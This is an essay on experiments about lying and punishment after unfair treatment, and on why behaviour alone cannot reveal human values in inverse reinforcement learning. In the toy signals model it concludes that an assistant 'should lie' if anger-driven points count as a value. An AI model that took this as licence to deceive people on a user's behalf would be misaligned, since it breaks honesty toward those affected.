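Custodians reported 14% of red signals as green in the equal and equitable scheme, and 34% in the scheme that paid the better performer less. A typical custodian saw 12 or 13 red signals, so the difference is two or three extra lies, worth about $1.50.

Both inequitable schemes produced more of these lies than either equitable one, but the evidence is not strong. The p-values against the equal and equitable scheme were 0.011 for the equal and inequitable scheme and 0.019 for the unequal and inequitable one. Against the unequal and equitable scheme, they were 0.067 and 0.061. Galeotti and colleagues used a significance threshold of 10%, but the last two comparisons would not be significant at the more usual 5%. Each scheme had 17 to 24 custodians, so a few unusually honest or dishonest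 people could change the results.

The two equal schemes are the most informative about motive. Both partners had earned the same amount, so a custodian who lied created a gap in their pay. Custodians still lied more when they had outperformed the owner than when the two had performed equally well. Envy can't explain this. The custodians may have believed that better work deserves better pay or, on less principled grounds, that working well entitled them to a little extra. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, because every lie that corrected the pay also enriched the liar.

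Custodians could also lie at their own expense, by reporting a green signal as red. They did this less than 20% of the time in every scheme, with no reliable difference between schemes. In the two equitable schemes, these costly lies were about as common as the profitable ones, which suggests that a good part of the 14% was carelessness. In the two inequitable schemes, profitable lies were more than twice as common as costly ones. Costly lies in this task benefited the owner, and custodians had no way to hurt the owner without gaining from it, so the experiment couldn't test whether anybody would lie for fairness at a loss to themselves.

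Thirteen of the 82 custodians told mostly profitable lies and a few costly ones. Galeotti and colleagues suspect that they told the costly ones to look distracted instead of dishonest. Six others made no such effort and reported green every time, which gave them the whole $15. Two of them were in the scheme that had already paid them $10 and the owner $3.

### Making someone else pay

In a second experiment, with 232 new students, Galeotti and colleagues removed the owner, so a lie took money from the experimenters' budget and could not even things out between two participants. High performers who had earned $3 while low performers earned $10 still lied more than high performers in the other two schemes tested (p = 0.003 and 0.006). According to the statistical model, they reported about 57% of red signals as green, compared with 32% under unequal but equitable pay and 31% under equal pay.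 Paying everyone the same for unequal work no longer made a difference to lying.

The underpaid students lied at least as much when there was no overpaid partner to take the money from. The obvious explanation is that they wanted compensation and didn't mind where it came from. Another possibility is that some resented the pay scheme and thought it right to take the money from the experimenters, who had designed it. Galeotti and colleagues begin their paper with a line from Jon Elster, who asked why people who feel exploited should not "rip off the system in return".

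*Fairness and Cheating* (Houser, Vetter and Winter, 2010; journal version 2012) describes an experiment in Munich in which 502 students played a dictator game with €8. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and earned €1 for reporting heads or €3 for tails. A lie cost the experimenters €2 and left the dictator's earnings unchanged, so it could not punish the dictator for acting unfairly.

If a share c of people report tails whatever the coin shows, and the rest are honest, the expected share of tails is c + (1 − c)/2. The share of cheats is therefore twice the share of tails, minus one. Among recipients who got nothing from the dictator, 82% reported tails, which implies that 65% were cheats. Among those who got something, 73% reported tails, which implies that 46% were cheats.

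Houser and colleagues report p = 0.004 for this difference, and p = 0.008 for the difference between recipients who called the dictator unfair or rather unfair and those who did not. These values are too low. Treating the implied numbers of cheats as observed counts reproduces both values exactly, but only the reported heads and tails were observed. A standard test on those reports gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.12. This is consistent with the paper's own regression, in which the effect of receiving nothing is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%.

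In a separate treatment, 238 people filled in a questionnaire and received a randomly drawn payment. The lowest earners reported tails 71% of the time and the others 72%. Houser and colleagues conclude that unfair treatment encourages cheating but a low income alone does not, which seems to contradict Leib and colleagues' third experiment. The results may differ because Leib and colleagues' recipients knew that a particular person held the other 18 shekels, whereas the low earners in Munich knew only that some people in the room had more. It is also possible that the results don't conflict, because the effect of getting nothing from a dictator was not reliably larger than the effect of drawing the lowest payment.

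### Unfairness or deceit?

People may feel freer to lie to someone who has lied to them. In *Revenge is not blind*, Peleg, Hochman and colleagues (2021) separated this reason for lying from a reaction to unfairness. They told participants that their opponents were real people, but the opponents were simulated.

In the second of their two studies, 231 people online each received €2.50 from a supposed dictator. The dictator had either split the money fairly or kept more, and had either told the truth about the size of the pot or understated it. Participants then repeatedly judged which half of a square contained more dots. One side always paid more, and the participant's winnings came out of the dictator's earnings. The cheating score was the percentage of errors that paid the participant minus the percentage that cost them money.

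| | Dictator told the truth | Dictator lied |
|---|---|---|
| Fair split | 15.5 | 29.9 |
| Unfair split | 25.5 | 37.3 |

On average, a dictator's lie raised the score by about 13 points (p = 0.007) and an unfair split raised it by about 9 (p = 0.067). These results support the conclusion that people cheat more against someone who deceived them, and probably also somewhat more against someone who was merely unfair. Peleg and colleagues go further and conclude that dishonesty drives retaliation more strongly than unfairness does, but the difference between 13 and 9 could easily be due to chance.

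The first study, with 197 students in Tel Aviv, used an ultimatum game, so participants could punish an unfair offer by rejecting it, which broke no rule. The 48 who rejected an unfair but honest offer then cheated in the dots task, with an average score of 43.6, compared with 20.6 for the 18 who accepted such an offer. Participants chose whether to reject, so those who did may have been angrier from the start. They had also given up money that they might have wanted to win back. Even so, an AI assistant that found its user an honest way to punish someone could not assume that the user would then lose interest in a dishonest way.

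Peleg and colleagues also gave these students a lie detector test, which measured sweating while they answered questions about cheating. Students with an unfair proposer sweated less than those with a fair one, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a clearer conscience. But students who had cheated a lot sweated no more than those who had cheated little, so it is doubtful that the test measured guilt about cheating.

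Li, Turel and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Serving Dishonesty Partially Substitutes Fairness in Motivating Cooperation*, compared lies that hurt an opponent with lies that profit the liar. In Chongqing, 240 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program they believed was a person. The program either mostly cooperated or mostly defected. After every ten games, the students threw a die in private and reported the number. Honest reports would average 3.5. When the points went to the student, reports averaged 4.32. When the points only came off the opponent's total, they averaged 3.89. Students thus seem to have lied to hurt an opponent even when they earned nothing by it, though less than they lied to enrich themselves. These averages include students whose opponent had mostly cooperated, so some of the harmful lies may have come from a wish to win.

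### A finding in doubt

*Dishonesty in the Name of Equity* (Gino and Pierce, 2009) describes two experiments in which a lottery made some participants richer than others. Gino and Pierce report that envy led people to dishonestly hurt richer partners, even when they lost money by doing so. If that is right, some people will give up money to break a rule in order to reduce an inequality, so greed can't be their reason.

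The journal's page for the article shows no retraction notice, but there are serious reasons for caution. Uri, Joe and Leif, who write the blog Data Colada, presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote, and journals have retracted all four. Gino sued the three bloggers and Harvard University. Two of the four papers had appeared in *Psychological Science*, which also published the 2009 article. According to Fortune (2023), Gino's lawyers said she saw a retraction in that journal as necessary, but they denied that the published data differed from the original data, on the grounds that no original data were available.

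Gino's co-authors have also recorded who handled the data in their joint papers. The entry for the 2009 article, Many Co-Authors' *Living #130*, shows that Gino helped collect the data for the first experiment and that Pierce does not have the raw data. This doesn't prove anything is wrong with the article, but its claim about costly lies needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

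Galeotti and colleagues used the article to decide how many students they needed for their first experiment. They assumed an effect of about 30 percentage points, the average across this article and another by the same pair. In the experiment, the average rates of profitable lying under the four pay schemes differed by at most about 20 points. An experiment designed to detect a 30-point effect can easily miss or exaggerate a 20-point one.

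### Unfair institutions

More recent studies look at unfair systems instead of unfair partners. *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions* (2023), a preregistered online experiment with 1,038 people, examined how biased enforcement of rules affects contributions to a public good. People complied less when the institution was biased than when it was fair.

*Dishonesty When the Game Is Unfair* reports two experiments in a simulated society in which every participant belonged to the middle class. When inequality was high, participants were more likely to leave taxable income undeclared (479 people) and cheated more for their own benefit (228 people). Being at the bottom can't explain the difference, since their position was the same in both conditions. *Meritocracy or malfeasance* (2025), from the same three research centres as Galeotti and colleagues' paper, also finds that people follow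 civic rules less when rewards don't match merit.

Houser and colleagues describe some field evidence from a 1990 study by Jerald Greenberg of a company that temporarily cut wages after losing a large contract. Managers at one site explained the cut carefully, while workers at another thought it unfair. Employee theft rose substantially at the second site but not at the first.

People who steal from an employer or evade tax gain from doing so, and the loss falls on an organisation or the public, often not on whoever caused the unfairness. Studies of these behaviours are good evidence that unfairness weakens people's respect for rules, but poor evidence that rule-breakers are trying to restore fairness, because someone who had stopped caring about the rules would do the same.

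### How common is it?

Only a minority of people with an unfair share lie to harm the other person when they gain nothing from lying. Across Leib and colleagues' two die experiments (their second and third), 22 of the 160 people with an unfair share (14%) consistently lied to cut the other person's pay, while 73 (46%) consistently lied to raise it. None of the 114 people with a fair share lied to harm. Among people with an unfair share, the rate of consistent lying to harm was 24% in the second experiment and 10% in the third. The lower figure is probably the better guide because the third experiment was larger and preregistered, although falsely reporting a 1 instead of a 3 also took away only 2 shekels there, compared with 4 in the second. The share enforcing fairness may be smaller still, since half of the recipients in the third experiment had a counterpart who had done nothing unfair.

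After unfair treatment, people lie much more often when lying earns them money, but many people lie for money even when they are treated fairly. In the two inequitable schemes that Galeotti and colleagues tested with an owner, 25 of 41 custodians (61%) told more profitable lies than costly ones, compared with 12 of 41 (29%) in the two equitable schemes. Unfairness seems to account for about 32 of those 61 percentage points. In Houser and colleagues' experiment, the implied share of cheats was 19 points higher among recipients who got nothing than among those who got something.

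These tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the rough proportions matter for a value learner. If it observed ten people like the custodians in the inequitable schemes, about six would cheat. Three of those six would probably have cheated under fair pay too. Perhaps one or two of the six would have lied to cut the other person's pay with nothing to gain, but the learner's observations would not show which ones.

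## Can behaviour alone show whether the rule-breaking was valued?

Behaviour alone cannot show whether someone valued breaking the rule. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a learner able to predict everything a person would do still could not infer from those predictions alone what the person wanted. Learning values is possible, but the learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observing them.

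### Any reward function fits

The proof assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person would teach the learner nothing more. The learner still has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner produces a policy p(R) from the reward function, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy when p(R) = π.

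Any reward function can be made compatible with π by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The recipient who enters a false 1 after opening a stingy envelope might therefore want revenge, honesty or something unrelated to the envelope, since each of these goals fits the behaviour perfectly under some planner. An assistant that doesn't know the real goal has no safe choice either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

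Mindermann and Armstrong describe three pairs that fit any behaviour and explain none of it. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would do for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the same behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Fully rational: picks the act with the highest score | One point for whatever the person does, zero for anything else | Copy the recipient, misread dice included |
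| Anti-rational: picks the act with the lowest score | Minus one point for whatever the person does, zero for anything else | Avoid whatever the recipient would do |

### Simpler explanations are no better

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

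Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, such as an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify how biased the person is and when. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even a full record of behaviour doesn't show how much of each price reflects taste and how much reflects bias.

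We cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour. If we reverse the sign of the true reward function and also make the planner aim for low scores instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the program describing the planner and reward grows by little more than two minus signs.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, although someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest program. The claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments. Even without that conjecture, the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity fails as a method, because an assistant that confused a goal with its opposite would be worse than useless. An appendix to the preprint, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences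 of irrational agents* (2017), covers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would probably let in mixtures of them.

### Normative assumptions

IRL often gives sensible results in practice because its designers choose the planner in advance, usually one that models people as making noisy choices. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody could deduce from observation alone. People also rely on such assumptions. When someone loses a game of chess, we assume that they wanted to win and played badly, although their moves fit equally well with the theory that they wanted to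 lose and played well. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

A learner that studies the false report of 1 might assume that what people do in anger reveals less about their values than what they do when calm, which seems reasonable. Other people think that anger shows what a person really cares about. The recipient's reports cannot show which view is right, because they would be the same under either one.

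### Three people with the same reports

A learner can make strong assumptions and still face several explanations. Suppose two people did equally good work, but one earned $3 and the other $10. The underpaid person then sees six private signals, each red or green, and reports them, much like the custodians in Galeotti and colleagues' experiment. Each report of green moves $0.25 from the overpaid partner to the reporter, and a report of red moves nothing. The learner assumes noisy choice and the following utility function:

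U = m × own money − f × unfair gap − c × number of lies

The unfair gap is the partner's money minus the reporter's, in dollars. It stays above zero because six signals are too few to close it. Reporting a red signal as green earns $0.25, narrows the gap by $0.50 and adds one lie. Its score relative to telling the truth is therefore 0.25m + 0.50f − c.

Suppose three people dislike lying equally, with c = 3. The fairness-driven person cares about the gap but not about money (f = 4, m = 0), so a lie scores 2 − 3 = −1. The self-serving person cares about money but not about the gap (m = 8, f = 0), so a lie also scores 2 − 3 = −1. Both are reasonably careful, with β = 1. The error-prone person cares about neither, so a lie scores −3, but this person is careless, with β = 1/3. The noisy-choice formula multiplies the score by β, which gives −1 again, so all three misreport 27% of red signals.

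Their behaviour diverges when the payoffs change:

| What a false report of green does | Fairness-driven | Self-serving | Error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves $0.25 from the partner to the reporter | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Moves $0.50 from the partner to the reporter | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Takes $0.25 from the partner and gives the reporter nothing | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| Takes $0.75 from the partner and costs the reporter $0.25 | 27% | 1% | 27% |

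When lying no longer earns money, the self-serving person lies only 5% of the time, the fairness-driven person lies less than before, at 12%, and the error-prone person lies as often as before. But rates of 12% and 5% are hard to tell apart. Suppose a learner knows all the weights and starts with even odds between the fairness-driven and self-serving types. If the person is fairness-driven, the learner needs around 80 red signals to reach odds of 20 to 1. When lying costs the reporter $0.25, it needs about five.

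None of these variations can show whether the fairness-driven person values fairness. Suppose a fourth person's reward function contains only the dislike of lying, but when this person is angry, their planner adds four points for every dollar that an act takes off the gap. Each act gets the same total score as it does for the fairness-driven person, so the two behave identically in every row of the table and in any other version of the task. Their assistants should still act differently. A lie that moves $0.50 narrows the gap by $1, which adds four points. If those points are a value, the lie scores 4 − 3 = +1, and the assistant should lie. If they are a bias, the lie scores −3, and the assistant should tell the truth.

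### Inferring values from ultimatum-game play

In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) tested how much ambiguity remains when the learner knows the planner. They simulated proposers in an ultimatum game, each demanding a share of 1,000 units from a new opponent in each of 20 rounds.

Each simulated person had two hidden settings: how much they valued wealth over fairness, and how much weight they gave to their own values rather than to the social norm. They estimated the norm as the midpoint between the lowest demand their opponents had rejected and the highest they had accepted. Their next demand was a weighted average of the demand that best fit their values and the one that best fit the norm. The researchers tuned the simulation to 5,950 demands and replies by real people.

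The learner was given everything except the two settings and tried 19,392 combinations of them. After ten rounds, it found a single best combination for only 57.4% of the simulated people. With very few rounds, dozens of combinations typically fitted equally well. The learner still predicted the demands in its data very accurately, so accurate predictions did not show that it had found the right values.

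The same demand can reflect different values. Someone who demands 600 may want 600 and ignore the norm, or they may want 700, see 500 as the norm and demand the midpoint. If the norm rises to 540, the first person will still demand 600, while the second will demand 620. To tell them apart, the learner needs to see whether the demand changes when the norm does.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compared two ways of arranging this. In the first, the learner took over as responder and chose which demands to accept or reject so as to widen the range of replies. This raised the share of unique answers to 86.7% after an average of 8.2 further rounds. In the second, the learner asked counterfactual questions, such as what the person would demand next if an opponent had accepted an offer instead of rejecting it. This raised the share to 83.5% after an average of 1.8 questions.

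Real people's values would be harder to infer. The simulated people followed the learner's model exactly and answered hypothetical questions without error, but according to the paper, a real person may struggle to imagine a past round going differently. The simulated people also had no reason to hide their motives. A learner could ask a custodian whether they would have lied if the money had gone back to the experimenters, but a custodian who is ashamed of lying for money has a reason to say yes even if that is untrue.

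### Learning the planner from examples

A learner could try to discover people's biases from data instead of assuming them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some of these people were short-sighted, others were over- or underconfident, and some also made random errors. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward someone would earn by pursuing the goals the learner had inferred.

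| What the learner assumed | Share of available reward earned |
|---|---|
| It knew the true reward functions for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| People were close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People followed noisy choice exactly | 79.7% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimal people | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row, which fitted the planner and the rewards together, learned almost nothing about what people wanted, but it was the best at predicting what people without random errors would do in new grids. It predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that assumed people were close to optimal. Choosing between these methods by their predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at learning what people wanted.

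In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. The network achieves nearly the highest possible score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, and it works even when the behaviour is far from optimal. The behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use, but nobody has to describe it.

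This is probably the most practical answer to the theorem when true rewards are available. Researchers know the rewards in a grid world because they wrote them, but they don't know the reward function of a student who lies after opening a stingy envelope. Experimenters could pay people to pursue a set goal and record their mistakes, but this would show how people pursue an assigned goal, not what they want when they feel cheated. For rule-breaking enforcement, somebody has to decide which examples count as valued and label them accordingly, which puts the normative assumption in the labels.

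### How accurate must the model of the person be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred values. An early simulation study, *Human irrationality* (2021), found that modelling people as choosing noisily when they had other biases led to very poor inferences. Inferences were often much better when the model had the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. This suggests that, when people break rules to enforce fairness, knowing whether anger or greed is distorting their choices matters more than measuring exactly how strong it is.

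Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward, but only if the error falls on exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, under a condition that excludes such contrived cases, the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The closer the model came to how these people played, the better the learner inferred where they were trying to land.

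Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic. They find that even a very small error about how much the person discounts the future, or about how acts lead to outcomes, can make a learner infer a reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one. They also find that the noisy-choice model is robust to a wrong β. In the signals example, a learner that assumed β = 0.5 instead of 1 would double every weight, and the assistant's decisions would stay the same.

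The two papers seem to conflict, since Hong and colleagues show that an error about discounting does only limited harm. Their results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single set of reward parameters and measure the error in those parameters, while Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function and take the worst case. A designer who already knows that only money, fairness and honesty matter is closer to Hong and colleagues' more optimistic result, but treating this as known is a strong normative assumption.

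Mistakes about what a person believed are a particular danger when a learner interprets punishment. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, the sender never learned of the lie. A recipient who wrongly thought the sender would find out might have lied to teach the sender a lesson. A learner that assumed the recipient knew the facts would instead infer that the recipient valued taking revenge in secret. In a simpler case, a driver who overlooks a patch of ice behaves much like one who enjoys driving on it, so when *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fits a standard IRL model to inattentive behaviour, it includes a bonus for driving on ice.

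### Choosing informative situations

The example of the signals shows that a well-chosen situation can help a lot. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with the planner fixed, some ambiguity about rewards remains however much data a learner has. For instance, a bonus for reaching a situation has no effect on behaviour if the person loses it on leaving. Observing behaviour in varied environments reduces this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that rewards learned in sufficiently different environments carry over to new ones, even if the learner cannot determine them completely. The ambiguity between planner and reward is harder to reduce, because a strange planner can fit the behaviour in every environment.

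People also learn as they go, which limits what their choices reveal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose choices become, on average, as good as always making the single best choice. An observer can work out which act is best for such a person but not, in general, how much better it is than the alternatives. If a custodian settles on honesty when a lie pays $0.25, the observer can't tell whether $0.50 would change their mind.

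In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system can detect a biased user. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes a third of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a 60% success rate and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really has that rate. From the choices alone, an observer can do no better than guess which user it is watching.

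Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making a favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user eventually abandons it, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every bias. If a user misses some successes but always recognises a failure, they interpret forced failures as an unbiased user would.

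A similar test might help with someone who punishes cheats because they believe punishment reforms them. An experimenter could show this person cheats who don't improve after being punished and see whether the person stops punishing. But people who punish for revenge, or from the stubborn habit of retaliation that Morris and colleagues described, would also continue. The learner can use the test to detect a biased belief only if it already assumes that the person is punishing to get results.

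### Asking people what they value

Asking the recipient whether they stand by the lie only yields more behaviour, which also comes from a planner with its own biases. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In one study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

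Asking more questions won't correct an answer that is wrong in the same way every time. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses two possible reward functions that differ only in a small set of cases, which are also the only cases where feedback is unreliable. With a limited number of questions, a learner cannot reliably tell the two apart unless it has a way to find those cases and aim its questions at them. Lies told in response to unfairness are plausibly such a case, because people may be honest about most of their values and still make excuses for these lies.

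A learner could also lower β for answers that look biased, which gives them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues for adjusting β for each response instead of for a whole type of situation. A learner that lowered β for everything people did after unfair treatment would also discount those who were treated badly and still told the truth. But the learner must already have judged the false reports to be biased before it can lower β for them alone.

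What people say can still be good evidence if the learner first decides which statements count. One option is to count only what the person approves of after reflection, as the definition of an endorsed value does. This is a normative assumption, and philosophers dispute how such reflection should work. But it gives the learner a reason to treat the fairness-driven liar differently from the liar whose planner adds four points in anger, provided that only the first still approves of the lie once calm.

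## Is rule-breaking enforcement an endorsed value, and how would that be checked?

The case that rule-breaking enforcement expresses an endorsed value depends on how much the enforcer loses by it, how closely it follows unfairness, and how much other people approve of it.

Someone who gives something up for an aim presumably cares about it. People do pay to punish unfairness by honest means, even if they will never meet the offender again, but it is much less clear that they will pay to break a rule. The lies that Leib and colleagues studied cost no money, and the main report of lies that did is Gino and Pierce's 2009 article, whose data are in doubt. A liar may still feel discomfort or risk being caught. But giving something up for an aim shows only how much someone wants it at the time. A smoker who walks two miles in the rain for cigarettes wants them badly, but may still wish they had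 never started smoking.

In Leib and colleagues' die experiments, only people with an unfair share consistently lied to harm others. This pattern doesn't show whether the lying reflects a value or a bias, because biases have triggers too. A short-tempered person may shout only when provoked and regret it every time. Whether a person or a random device had set the amount also made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit a rule about how to treat others.

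### What spectators think of a lie that evens things out

Dimant and Gesche (2023), in *Nudging enforcers*, measured how much other people excuse a lie that reduces an inequality. Two people did the same work for $1.50 each and then entered a lottery that would give one of them another $2.50. One held three tickets. The other, the reporter, rolled a virtual five-sided die and received as many tickets as the number they reported. A reporter who rolled a 1 had a one-in-four chance of winning and could make the odds equal by reporting a 3. A reporter who rolled a 3 already had an even chance and could gain an advantage by reporting a 5.

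A representative sample of 1,240 working-age Americans then decided how much to fine the reporter for each possible exaggeration, up to $1.50, at no cost to themselves. On average, they imposed 43.6% of the maximum fine (about 65 cents) for lies that brought the odds closer together, and 52.8% (about 79 cents) for lies of the same size that pushed the odds apart. They still punished lies that made the odds more equal, but fined them about a sixth less, roughly the same reduction as for a lie one ticket smaller.

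Dimant and Gesche found similar leniency in a second study, in which 225 people imagined a coworker taking a bribe and chose how much evidence to hand over. If the coworker had missed out on a bonus for reasons outside their control, participants handed over enough evidence for an average 62.3% chance of punishment. If the coworker had received the same bonus as the participant, the average was 77.8%.

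Some of this leniency may come from uncertainty about the norm. In a third study, 1,519 people guessed how most others would rate a particular lie. For a lie that equalised the odds, their guesses split about evenly between "somewhat appropriate", "somewhat inappropriate" and "very inappropriate". Other participants, who first learned that most people had reported honestly or that most people thought reporters should, rated the lies about equally badly, whatever their effect on the odds. But similar information did not remove the leniency in the bribery study, where the two chances of punishment stayed about 15 points apart with or without it. People can know that a rule forbids something and still think that some people who break it deserve a lighter punishment.

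The lottery lies differ from the false report of 1 in ways that could matter. The reporters gained from lying, and nobody had treated them unfairly, since a die had decided how many tickets they deserved. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that views of fairness vary between countries largely because people disagree about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. People's views on this may affect whether they see a reporter's lie as a correction or only as a theft.

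People disagree about enforcement even when nobody lies. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate how appropriate various responses were to acts like depleting a shared resource or wearing headphones at a funeral. On a scale from 0 to 5, doing nothing had the highest average rating (2.67), followed by making an angry remark (2.61), gossip (2.40) and avoiding the offender (2.02). Physical confrontation, measured with different scenarios, averaged 1.80. Doing nothing ranked first in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26.

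Almost everywhere, people found sanctions more appropriate for worse offences. The offences were all fairly minor, so the high rating for doing nothing may not extend to serious cheating. Physical confrontation is probably the closest of these responses to rule-breaking enforcement, because it often breaks a rule itself. People in richer countries tended to rate it as less appropriate and gossip as more appropriate. An assistant that learned which kinds of enforcement people approve of in one country could therefore be wrong about its users in another.

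### Whose standard do punishers enforce?

People might punish because they think others expect it, even if they don't care about the norm themselves. Čellárová and Stäbler (2024), in *Social Norm Perceptions in Third-Party Punishment*, tested this with 296 punishers in an online experiment at a Czech university. Each punisher had 50 crowns and could spend them on fining a dictator who had shared 0, 10, 40 or 50 crowns out of 100. Every crown spent took three from the dictator. On average, the punishers said a dictator should give 29.8 crowns, thought the other participants would say 24.4, and thought dictators really gave 19.6.

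Higher answers to each of the three questions, considered separately, went with more punishment. When Čellárová and Stäbler put all three answers into one statistical model, people still punished more if their own standard was higher or if they thought dictators usually gave more, but they punished less if they thought other people had high standards. The researchers suggest that people feel less need to step in when they expect others to do it.

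The punishers' own opinions predicted their behaviour better than their idea of public opinion did, which gives some support to the endorsement reading, but this evidence is mostly correlational. Čellárová and Stäbler also randomly assigned people to different roles to test whether norms cause punishment, but this could not separate the effects of the three answers. The punishers had also said only what a dictator should give. Someone can believe that a dictator should give half and still think it wrong to fine those who don't, or to lie to them.

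Opinions may also change to fit actions. In one group, which only punished between the two rounds of questions, the amount people thought a dictator should give rose from 31.5 to 34.8 crowns. The rise was similar whether they had punished a lot or a little, so it may have come from thinking about the game rather than from a need to justify the fines. Either way, asking people about their values just after they have punished someone may give a learner a stricter answer than asking them beforehand.

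### Does the wish to punish survive a delay?

If people reject unfair offers only because they are angry, they should reject fewer of them once they have calmed down. *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010; journal version 2011) tested this with 168 students in Maastricht, who played an ultimatum game over €10. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer. The others saw the offer, filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes and then answered.

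The delay made responders much more likely to accept low offers. No responder accepted an offer of €1 straight away, but 66% did after the questionnaire. Acceptance of €2 offers rose from 16% to 75%. Each condition had only 42 responders, and most of the percentages for low offers are based on a few people, but the difference for all offers of €2 or less is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008).

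A much larger experiment found far less change after a day. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) had 1,250 people play an ultimatum game online, in which the proposer could offer either €5 or €2 out of €10. Twenty-four hours after answering, each responder received an email with an unexpected chance to change their mind. Of the 94 responders offered €2 in cash, 40 rejected it at first and 37 in the end. Other pairs played for lottery tickets that had the same average value but prizes of €500. Among the 112 responders offered two tickets, rejections fell from 31 to 23.

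The same €2 offer became far more acceptable after ten minutes in Maastricht but hardly more acceptable after a day online. One possible reason is that the online responders had already answered before the delay, so changing their answer meant admitting a mistake, while the Maastricht responders had not yet committed to anything. But *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues, 2014) points out that asking people to reconsider makes them more likely to change their answers, which would make it more impressive that the online responders mostly kept theirs. According to its review, other experiments with delays also disagree, with some finding more acceptance and others no effect.

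In Ferguson and colleagues' own experiment, 204 students each answered 64 offers to split £10, after delays of 1 to 15 seconds. With more time, they rejected mildly unfair offers of £4 more often, but they rejected most offers of £1 however long they waited. This suggests that a few seconds' thought can make people less forgiving. However, the evidence that the effect of time depended on the offer was weak (p = 0.0285 on a one-sided test, or about 0.057 on the usual two-sided test).

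A delay also doesn't guarantee reflection. Some of the students in Maastricht spent their ten minutes answering questions about their favourite colour. They may have decided that rejecting the offer would be petty, or they may have lost interest without concluding that the unfairness didn't matter.

### Which impulse does self-control restrain?

Brain-stimulation experiments seem to contradict the idea that people punish because they fail to control their anger. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (2006), Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), which *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders* describes as strongly associated with self-control. People then accepted more unfair offers, although they still judged them to be very unfair.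 If self-control held back an angry urge to reject unfair offers, disrupting it should have led to more rejections.

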